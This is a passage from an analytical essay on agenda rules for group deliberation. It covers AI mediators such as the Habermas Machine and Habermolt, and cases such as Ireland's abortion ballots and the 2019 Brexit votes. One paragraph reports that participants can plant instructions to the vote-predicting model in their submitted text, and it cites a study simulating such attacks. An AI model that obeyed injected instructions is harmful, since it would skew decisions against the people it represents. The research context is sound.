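To see why this works, suppose that three people would all rate a missing statement at 6, but each ended up with a statement they rated lower. When the procedure set aside the first of them, all three were still available, so the model could have chosen the missing statement. At least three people must have rated whatever it chose instead at 6 or above, including the person set aside, which contradicts the assumption that this person ended up with a statement they rated below 6.

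This proof assumes that the language model can correctly predict how highly each participant would rate any statement, including ones they have never seen, and that it can find the best statement among everything it could write. These are strong assumptions, and neither is exactly true of a real model. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer et al., 2025) uses an approximate version of the standard and also lets statements have different costs within a fixed budget. But an approximate guarantee still depends on how large the model's errors are, which participants can't easily check for themselves.

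The group also still has to choose among the statements on the slate, which may contradict one another, as P, Q and R do if they propose different budgets. The guarantee is therefore best suited to deciding what goes on the ballot, and a counting rule such as Schulze's can then determine the winner. *Deliberative Machines*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, instead builds fairness into the writing of a single statement. It treats the text as a series of small choices, each adding a fragment of a word, and represents the participants' preferences in that process.

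### How the Habermas Machine selects its drafts

The Habermas Machine runs two kinds of election, one with predicted votes and one with real ones. A language model with 70 billion parameters writes 16 drafts from the participants' opinions, and a second model with 1.4 billion parameters predicts how each person would rank them. The Schulze method then picks a winner from these predicted rankings, and the system discards the other 15 drafts. The system repeats this process until it has four winners. The participants rank these four themselves, and the system counts their rankings by the Schulze method too.

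The system therefore writes 64 drafts for each ballot and discards 60 of them before anyone reads them. If the predictions are accurate, this saves people a lot of tedious reading. If they are wrong, voters can still reject a bad draft on the ballot, but they can't choose a good one that the system has already discarded.

The smaller model gives each draft a score for each participant, based on the participant's written opinion. If drafts x and y have scores *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ, the predicted probability that the person prefers x is

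e^*s*ₓ / (e^*s*ₓ + e^*s*ᵧ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. The designers trained the model on earlier participants' rankings. It predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger model that was given instructions but no special training for the task.

A few wrong predictions can change the result. Suppose the model wrongly swaps the top two drafts for two of P's four supporters. Q now beats P 5 to 4 and R 7 to 2, so Q wins the simulated election and P never reaches the ballot.

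In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues say that the predictions must be equally accurate for everyone, and warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, and asking further questions when the model is unsure. They also acknowledge that the system had no mechanism for making the list of drafts diverse or representative, beyond preventing exact duplicates.

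When a language model predicts votes, participants can also cheat by writing instructions to the model in the text they submit, whereas on a ballot they can change only their own ranking. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulates such attacks using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom and finds that their effect varied with the balance of opinion in the group and the attacker's rhetorical strategy.

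### Whether sixteen drafts are enough

Chooi and colleagues question both the size of the list and the choice of the Schulze method. Under that method, three people in a group of five who share a favourite draft can always impose it, however much the other two dislike it. Chooi and colleagues instead favour the proportional veto core, a standard that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group of voters the power to block drafts in proportion to its size. Two people out of five, or 40 per cent, can block a draft if they both prefer more than 60 per cent of the list to it, which is at least ten drafts on a list of 16.

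A simple procedure meets this standard. Each of the five participants in turn strikes out the three remaining drafts they like least, which removes 15 of the 16 drafts. A clerk could run the procedure. The order of turns can affect which draft survives, so the group should choose the order by lot.

This version still depends on which 16 drafts the model happened to write. Chooi and colleagues therefore measure a group's blocking power against every draft the model might write, weighted by its probability, and allow a margin of error, ε. With a margin of 0.05, two people out of five can block a draft only if there is more than a 65 per cent chance that the model would write one they both prefer.

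They prove that if the model writes ln(1/δ)/ε drafts at random, the chance that none of them meets the standard is at most δ. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one acceptable draft, a margin (ε) of about 0.19 takes 16 drafts and a margin of 0.05 takes about 60. Finding out which draft is acceptable is harder. In the worst case the number needed grows with 1/ε², which is 400 when ε is 0.05, before constant factors. Few participants would read that many, so a strong guarantee for minorities may require predicted votes.

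Chooi and colleagues tested several selection methods on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the standard. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly did well, but significantly worse when they were not properly tuned to the population. The approach also leaves the operator to choose the model and its instructions, an important choice because it determines which drafts are likely, and so how much it takes to block one.

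### What the 2024 experiments found

The main evidence on how people respond to this kind of selection is now fairly old. Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023, using versions of the language model Chinchilla.

They compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group was trained as the mediator and promised a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The system's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. The lead is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who had no chance to revise their statements after critiques.

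The main experiments had 1,692 participants, who completed 1,047 rounds of discussion. In the final vote, they preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. They might have favoured the revision simply because it came last or because they had worked on it. Another 245 participants therefore ranked revised statements that the system had written with or without seeing their critiques. They preferred those written with the critiques, so the critiques accounted for at least part of the improvement.

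Opinions also moved closer together. The gap between the shares of a group on either side of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, but it did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

The later paper reports an ablation, in which researchers remove one component of the system at a time and see how much worse it performs. The simulated election accounted for most of the gain in endorsement, and the special training of the model that wrote the drafts accounted for less. Much of the system's success therefore came from discarding drafts that people were predicted to dislike. The finding doesn't show that the Schulze method in particular was responsible, because the simulated election includes both the predictions and the count. Another sensible way of counting the same predictions might have worked as well.

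### How much weight the minority received

To see whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues turned the texts into lists of numbers, as Briman and colleagues did. They placed every opinion and every group statement on a line from disagreement with the question to agreement. They worked out what mixture of majority and minority opinions would put the group statement at its position on the line.

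People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. It probably rose because the first statement suited the majority, so the minority had more to object to and the revision moved towards them.

This is encouraging for minorities, but the procedure didn't guarantee it. The 0.36 resulted from how the model responded to critiques, and a different model could give critiques more weight or none. The figure is also an average, as Chooi and colleagues point out, so some minorities may have had much less influence. Minorities' larger share of the text didn't bring them more support either. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the rounds that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

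### When AI representatives rank the drafts

Some newer systems remove the human vote. Habermolt is a public website on which AI agents deliberate for their users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *HABERMOLT* that the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents. An agent interviews its user, keeps a written record of their views, and can then join discussions without telling the user. It writes an opinion, ranks the available statements, and may add another if an important position seems to be missing.

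| | Habermas Machine, simulated election | Habermas Machine, participants' vote | Habermolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the drafts | A central model | A central model | Users' agents |
| Who ranks them | A model that predicts each person's ranking | The participants | Users' agents |
| Counting rule | Schulze | Schulze | Schulze |
| When the list closes | At 16 drafts | At four drafts | When the organizer closes the discussion, if ever |

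Habermolt divides the power to draft statements among many agents, which is roughly the remedy of letting participants submit drafts. It has no fixed deadline, so a new statement may arrive after agents have ranked the list. The platform then places the new statement in the middle of each agent's existing ranking until that agent reconsiders it.

This can delay a change of winner. Suppose nine agents have ranked only P and R, with R ahead by 5 to 4, and someone adds Q. With Q in the middle of every ranking, R beats both rivals by 5 to 4 and still wins. If the agents ranked Q as their users would, P would win. Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking for each agent in each deliberation, which suggests that agents rarely reconsidered.

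Users can correct anything their agent does, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site ever revised one. Low and colleagues also measured how similar opinions within the same discussion were, on a scale where 1 is the highest similarity. The average was 0.745 when agents wrote from memory and 0.649 when they first interviewed the user about the topic, although only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words.

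If agents share the biases of the model behind them, their errors won't cancel out. Suppose those biases make the agents representing Q's three supporters rank R above Q. R then beats both other drafts by 5 to 4, the same result as if those three people had voted strategically, though none of them intended it.

There is better evidence that agents can predict individual choices. In the Brazilian study in Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the others more accurately than the assumption that people always support their own side's proposals. Outperforming that assumption is a weak standard for letting an agent cast someone's vote, and the predicted choices came from people who had answered questions about similar policies.

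Low and colleagues also tested whether statements written by agents produced worse results than statements written by a central model. They applied ten methods to the same ten discussions and had two language models judge the outcomes. The table shows four of the methods. Representativeness is how often the judge thought a statement suited an agent's user better than one a model wrote in a single step. The practicality score runs from 1 to 5.

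| Method | Representativeness, by judge | Practicality, by judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze count | 0.62 and 0.93 | 2.2 and 1.5 |
| Agents write and rank, a different count | 0.57 and 0.88 | 2.3 and 1.6 |
| A central model writes 15 drafts, agents rank them | 0.24 and 0.36 | 2.3 and 1.8 |
| A central model writes one specific statement | 0.26 and 0.87 | 3.9 and 2.9 |

The results depended heavily on who wrote the drafts and little on the counting rule. This fits the idea that the power to draft matters more than the power to choose the counting rule, but authorship wasn't the only difference, since the agents' statements came from weeks of activity and the central model's from a single attempt. The judges disagreed sharply about the last method. Low and colleagues conclude that agents didn't recognize its statement as their own, but only one judge's scores support that.

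No user judged any of these statements. A more direct test would ask a random sample of users to rank the same drafts, substitute their rankings for those of their agents, and see whether the winner changes. An operator could also use the agents to shorten a long list, then let the people they represent judge the last four drafts.

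## How much agenda structure a deliberation needs

When participants rank every draft at once, nobody gains from choosing the order of votes. Fixed rules can also replace discretion in each of the other powers over the agenda, but every such rule has a drawback.

| Power | Fixed rule | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the issues | The operator publishes the question, and its division into issues, before anyone gives an opinion | A mediator reads the opinions and picks the division that leads to its favourite budget | The group can't correct a badly framed question |
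| Drafting options | Anyone may submit a draft, and all drafts stay hidden until a deadline | A mediator leaves out a draft that would change the winner | The list may be long and full of near-duplicates |
| Ordering votes | Participants rank all the options together, or draw the order by lot | An option wins because it came last | Long rankings are tiring, and a lot leaves the result to chance |
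| Admitting amendments | Any amendment on the published question goes to a vote if enough participants support it | A mediator buries an objection | Small minorities may not reach the threshold |
| Closing the process | Voting stops after a set number of rounds, and the result then faces the status quo | Redrafting never ends, or ends somewhere a majority likes less than no change | A good idea may arrive too late |

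Few decisions need all five rules, and how many a group needs depends mainly on what it is deciding.

### Four kinds of decision

A question with options on a single scale needs the least structure. If A, B and C are deciding only the bus budget, 4 million beats every other figure, so they can allow any proposal and the voting will still settle. They need only an agreed question and a closing time. Instead of making motions, they could each write down a figure and have a clerk announce the median. Exaggerating wouldn't help anyone. A, for example, wants to spend nothing, but any claim below 4 million doesn't change the median, and a higher claim could only raise it.

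This works only if people like options less the further they are from their favourite. Suppose B thinks half a bus service is worse than none, and so ranks 8 million first, nothing second and 4 million last. A always prefers the smaller budget, and C ranks 4 million first, 8 million second and nothing last. A majority then prefers nothing to 4 million, 4 million to 8 million, and 8 million to nothing. The clerk would still announce 4 million, because the clerk can't see the cycle from favourite figures alone. If there is any doubt, the participants should rank the options and use a published counting rule.

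When there are several separate issues, the group also needs to fix in advance how they are divided. It can then hold one vote on each, in any order. The operator can check beforehand that the issues are separate by asking participants whether any of their answers would change if another vote went the other way.

Linked issues need more agenda structure, as a budget with a fixed total shows. Suppose three people must divide 9 million between buses, parks and cycle lanes, and each wants to spend all of it on a different one. The median figure for every item is zero, so taking medians would leave the 9 million unspent. Averages would add up correctly, at 3 million each, but averaging lets people with moderate views gain by claiming extreme ones. The group therefore has to vote on complete budgets. It needs at least a rule that every budget must add up to the total, a shortlist that participants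 can add to, a single ranking, and a final vote between the top-ranked budget and the current one. If the links are less obvious than a shared total, someone must also find them.

An open-ended joint text is the only one of the four that needs judgement throughout, because writing a paragraph can't be reduced to a rule. But the steps around the writing can all be fixed in advance. The operator sets the question and the deadline, participants may submit their own drafts, and everyone ranks the drafts. After one round of critiques, they hold a final vote that includes the option of issuing no statement. The mediator then has discretion over little beyond its own wording.

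### Ireland's ballots on abortion

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had to decide on several issues and on a legal text. In April 2017, its members met for a fifth weekend on Article 40.3.3 of the constitution, which the Eighth Amendment had added in 1983 and which recognized an equal right to life for the mother and the unborn. In March, members had suggested topics for the ballot. Mary Laffoy, the judge who chaired the Assembly, then led the drafting with her staff, legal advisers and a steering group of members. They spent perhaps 15 hours drafting it, according to the transcript (Citizens' Assembly, 2017).

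They produced a sequence of ballots in which each result determined the next question. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) gives these results in its record of the weekend:

| Ballot | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the article in full, or not? | 12 to 79 |
| 2 | Repeal it, or replace or amend it? | 39 to 50 |
| 3 | Let parliament make the law, or address abortion in the constitution itself? | 51 to 38 |
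| 4B | For which reasons, and up to what stage of pregnancy, should abortion be lawful? | A majority for all 13 items |

The Citizens' Assembly's *Note on Voting Arrangements and Procedure for Final Weekend* (2017) set the voting rules in advance. Voting was secret, majorities were calculated without counting members who preferred not to state an opinion, and the chair would break ties. These rules already covered a case that one member asked about, in which most people stated no opinion.

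The wording was more open to amendment. Members accepted the first two ballots as drafted but changed the third. Both of its options referred to termination of pregnancy and "any rights of the unborn". One table proposed adding the rights of the woman to both. A member at another point wanted to delete the rights of the unborn, but only from the option that left the law to parliament. Laffoy adjourned to consult the lawyers, then allowed a vote on the addition but not on the deletion. The lawyers had argued that the deletion would blur the choice, because the two options would then differ in what they covered as well as in who would decide. Members adopted the addition by a show of hands. The Assembly's secretary stopped counting at 40, fewer than half of the 92 who then voted on the ballot, but the transcript records no objection.

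On the Sunday, members expanded the last ballot from eight reasons to thirteen. The University Times' *Citizens Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access* (2017) reported that this delayed the vote. The Assembly still finished that day. Allowing amendments didn't lead to endless revision, probably because each ballot had its own slot in the timetable and ended in a single vote.

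The order of the questions is easier to criticize. Ballot 2 set repeal against two other options combined, and members then chose between those two in Ballot 3. No ballot compared repeal with the winning option, leaving the law to parliament, so we can't tell which of the two a majority preferred. Plott and Levine used this kind of grouping on their flying club. One member, speaking for at least 13 others, complained that the chair had put too much emphasis on the legal uncertainty of repeal just before Ballot 2, and asked whether the result would have been different otherwise. Laffoy saw no basis for voting again. Other members resented the suggestion that they had been misled, and one objected to the lobbying in the room.

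The damage was probably limited. One of the lawyers, Oran Doyle, explained that many supporters of repeal wanted it to return power to parliament, and the winning option did that more reliably than repeal would have. But an operator who wanted to avoid the complaint could have asked members to rank the three routes on one ballot.

The last ballot also raises a question about who should decide what. Among those who stated a view, 64 per cent supported abortion without restriction as to reasons. Of that group, 48 per cent chose a limit of 12 weeks, 44 per cent a limit of 22 weeks, and 8 per cent no limit. Those three groups made up roughly 31, 28 and 5 per cent of everyone who stated a view.

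| Position | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Never for this reason | 36% | 36% |
| Up to 12 weeks | 31% | 67% |
| Up to 22 weeks | 28% | 95% |
| No limit | 5% | 100% |

If these positions lie on a single scale, the median is 12 weeks. But among only those who had supported the principle, the median is 22 weeks, because 52 per cent of them wanted a limit later than 12 weeks or none at all. A separate vote on the limit, open only to them, could therefore have moved the outcome by ten weeks. The law the Irish parliament passed in 2018 set the limit at 12 weeks.

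### Grouped proposals in France

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had far more to decide. Its 150 members, selected by lot, finished in June 2020 with 149 proposals for cutting emissions. They grouped the proposals into blocks and voted on each block, rejecting only a plan to shorten the working week to 28 hours.

Grouping made the number of votes manageable and kept related measures together, but near-unanimous support for a block is weak evidence of support for everything in it. Suppose a block contains three measures, and everyone likes two of them enough to accept the third. The block passes unanimously even if 60 per cent of members would have voted against the third measure on its own. A fixed rule could easily deal with this by letting, for instance, any ten members take a measure out of its block for a separate vote. Measures that only work together should still stay in one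 package.

### How the House of Commons rejected everything

In March 2019, the British House of Commons tried to find out what kind of Brexit a majority of its members could support. They first voted to take control of the day's business from the government. On 27 March, they voted yes or no by paper ballot on each of eight options the Speaker had selected from sixteen. All eight failed. The Speaker selected four options for a second round on 1 April, and those failed too. A customs union with the European Union lost by 273 votes to 276, and a second referendum by 280 to 292.

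The members never compared one option with another, so these results aren't evidence of a majority cycle, even though they look like the disorder that the coherence case predicts. One option might have beaten all the others.

The failure was closer to the reverse of the clinic example, where the residents approved three proposals that the town couldn't carry out together. The Commons rejected every option, although one of them was bound to happen. Leaving without a deal was the legal default if nothing else was agreed in time, and it lost by 160 votes to 400. Members could vote against the default and every alternative except their favourite without having to choose between them.

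The Commons had plenty of agenda structure. It had a list of options, a timetable and an official who chose what came to a vote. It lacked a rule for turning several votes into one decision. In the second round, the referendum got the most votes in favour and the customs union lost by the smallest margin, so which option came closest depends on how one counts. If members had ranked the options, including the default, a published counting rule would have produced a winner. They might still have refused to pass it into law, but they would have learned which option had the best claim to be adopted. On 3 April, a proposal for a third round of votes tied at 310 to 310, and the Speaker used his casting vote against it.

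Habermolt, the website where AI agents deliberate for their users, has the opposite gap, with a counting rule but no fixed closing time for its list of statements. Fixing this for such open-ended text would take, at minimum, two published dates, one after which nobody can add a statement and a later one by which every agent must rank the full list. With fixed dates, nobody has to judge whether the discussion has gone on long enough.

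### Experiments with groups of language models

Researchers have used groups of language models to compare procedures because a meeting of models is much easier to repeat than a meeting of citizens. In *From Debate to Deliberation*, Prakash (2026) gave 45 tasks to four copies of the same model, each with a different role. The models made private proposals, merged duplicates into at most five options, challenged and revised these, and then scored the best of them. A new option could enter only if it was clearly different from the others, looked likely to be better, came with evidence and arrived before a cutoff. If no option had won convincingly after two rounds, a fixed series of tie-breaking methods chose one.

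Prakash compared this procedure with a free debate among four models and with one model working alone. Another language model scored the answers out of 10, with no information about which method had produced them.

| Type of task | Number | Structured | Free debate | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining partial information | 5 | 9.56 | 9.03 | 9.25 |
| Revising after late evidence | 5 | 9.24 | 8.45 | 9.60 |
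| Finding risks | 5 | 8.48 | 7.83 | 8.85 |
| Competing valid positions | 5 | 8.15 | 8.24 | 8.87 |
| Policy | 10 | 8.55 | 8.03 | 8.82 |
| Software design | 10 | 8.13 | 5.78 | 8.73 |
| Routine | 5 | 5.39 | 8.58 | 7.88 |

On non-routine tasks, the structured procedure beat free debate by an average of 0.95 points. About three-fifths of that lead comes from the ten software tasks, where free debate did exceptionally badly. Structure made almost no difference on the tasks with competing valid positions, which most resemble a divided group, although five tasks are too few to be sure. It clearly hurt results on routine tasks, because the models invented disagreements about simple problems.

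The structured procedure also used about 62 times as much text as a single model, which scored higher overall, at 8.84 against 8.24. The fixed closing rule guaranteed that every session ended, but often without agreement, and tie-breaking methods had to decide 51 per cent of them. It is also unclear which parts of the procedure helped. When Prakash removed the roles, the required types of contribution and the closing procedure, one at a time, the average score never fell. The comparison is uneven because Prakash tested the reduced versions on only 25 of the tasks, but it gives no reason to think that every part of the structure was worth having.

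In a second study, *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) tested whether groups of models reach the same decision when given the same scenario in slightly different forms. Committees of five models discussed 12 policy scenarios for 20 rounds, with three options in each scenario. On a system where exact repeats gave identical results, the researchers changed only the wording or formatting of a scenario and kept its meaning the same. The committees' preferences still diverged over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed.

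The design of the committee affected how quickly this happened. Shimao and colleagues also used commercial models, whose results varied even when the prompt and settings stayed the same. In one scenario, the average distance between repeated runs grew by about 2 per cent a round when all five members were the same model and had no roles. Giving them roles raised this to about 6 per cent, mixing different models without roles to about 10 per cent, and doing both to about 5 per cent. Among the committees with roles, removing the chair, who synthesized the discussion, reduced the divergence more than removing any other role. Letting members see fewer past arguments also reduced it in all four scenarios tested.

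They call this drift "instability", by which they mean sensitivity to small changes, not majority cycles. The two can occur separately. A, B and C cycle through the same three budgets in the same order every time they start again, so their cycle is perfectly repeatable. A committee of models can reach a firm decision every time but change it when somebody rewords the question. Adding a chair may even make a committee more sensitive, which is some reason to doubt that a mediator's synthesis will steady a group.

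Models are also poor stand-ins for citizens. They have nothing at stake, and four copies of one model share most of their blind spots. A member who loses a vote in an assembly may feel cheated, organize others or leave, and neither study can capture these reactions. The sensitivity result is still a useful warning about the mediator. An operator could reword a group's opinions without changing their meaning, run the mediator again and see whether the drafts take a different position.

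### Leaving some discretion

Fixed rules can also fail in ways nobody foresaw. During the voting on Ballot 3 in Ireland, the secretary noticed that a word was missing from the ballot paper. She stopped the vote, had the officials discard the ballots already cast, and started again with a corrected version. A seemingly sensible rule against changing a ballot once voting has begun would have prevented this correction.

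Deciding whether proposals are duplicates also takes judgement. Several tables wanted to add socio-economic reasons to the last ballot. One of the lawyers, Rachael Walsh, thought the item on abortion on request already covered them, but she was willing to let the members decide. Another table pointed out that if that item failed, socio-economic reasons would fail with it. Members added the new item, and 72 per cent supported it, compared with 64 per cent for abortion without restriction. Merging the two items would have hidden this difference in support. An AI mediator that merged similar proposals on its own authority could easily make this mistake, since the wording of proposals doesn't show how people will vote on them.

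New issues are the hardest case for a fixed rule. When C objects that a draft on buses and parks ignores cyclists, the operator can't have planned for it. A rule could send every new issue to a later meeting unless, say, a third of the participants want to discuss it immediately. This avoids relying on the mediator's judgement, but the group may have to adopt a budget it already knows is incomplete.

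So it makes sense to give a mediator some discretion but limit how it can use it. The mediator could suggest merging duplicate proposals, and the people who wrote them could refuse. The list would sometimes be longer than necessary, but nobody's proposal would disappear without their consent. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes something similar for joint texts. Participants could contest how the system represents them, and people rather than the model would ratify the result. The design hasn't been tested yet, so there is no evidence on how often participants would use such a right.

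Another way to limit a chair's discretion is to let participants overturn the chair's rulings. Laffoy publicly explained why she refused to put the deletion to a vote, but the members did not get to vote on whether her refusal should stand. Such a vote would have taken a few minutes and shown whether they agreed with her. A mediator could announce each ruling with a reason and let it stand unless a majority objects.

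Letting a majority overturn the mediator's rulings can undermine rules that exist to restrain majorities. If the mediator rules (3,1) out of order under issue-by-issue voting, A and C will vote to overturn the ruling even if it clearly follows from the rule, and the cycle can start again.

The group therefore needs to distinguish the mediator's judgement calls from the published rules. A simple majority can safely overturn a decision about whether two drafts are duplicates, but suspending a published rule should take a special majority. In the Irish Assembly, with 92 members voting, a two-thirds majority would have meant 62 votes. Changing the definition of an issue should also take a special majority, because otherwise A and C could get their way by declaring buses and parks a single issue.

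Appeals need their own closing rule, or they will cause more delay. The group could allow one vote on each ruling, without debate, and make any suspension expire once the current decision is over. A special majority could then admit C's cyclists today without changing how the group handles its next budget.
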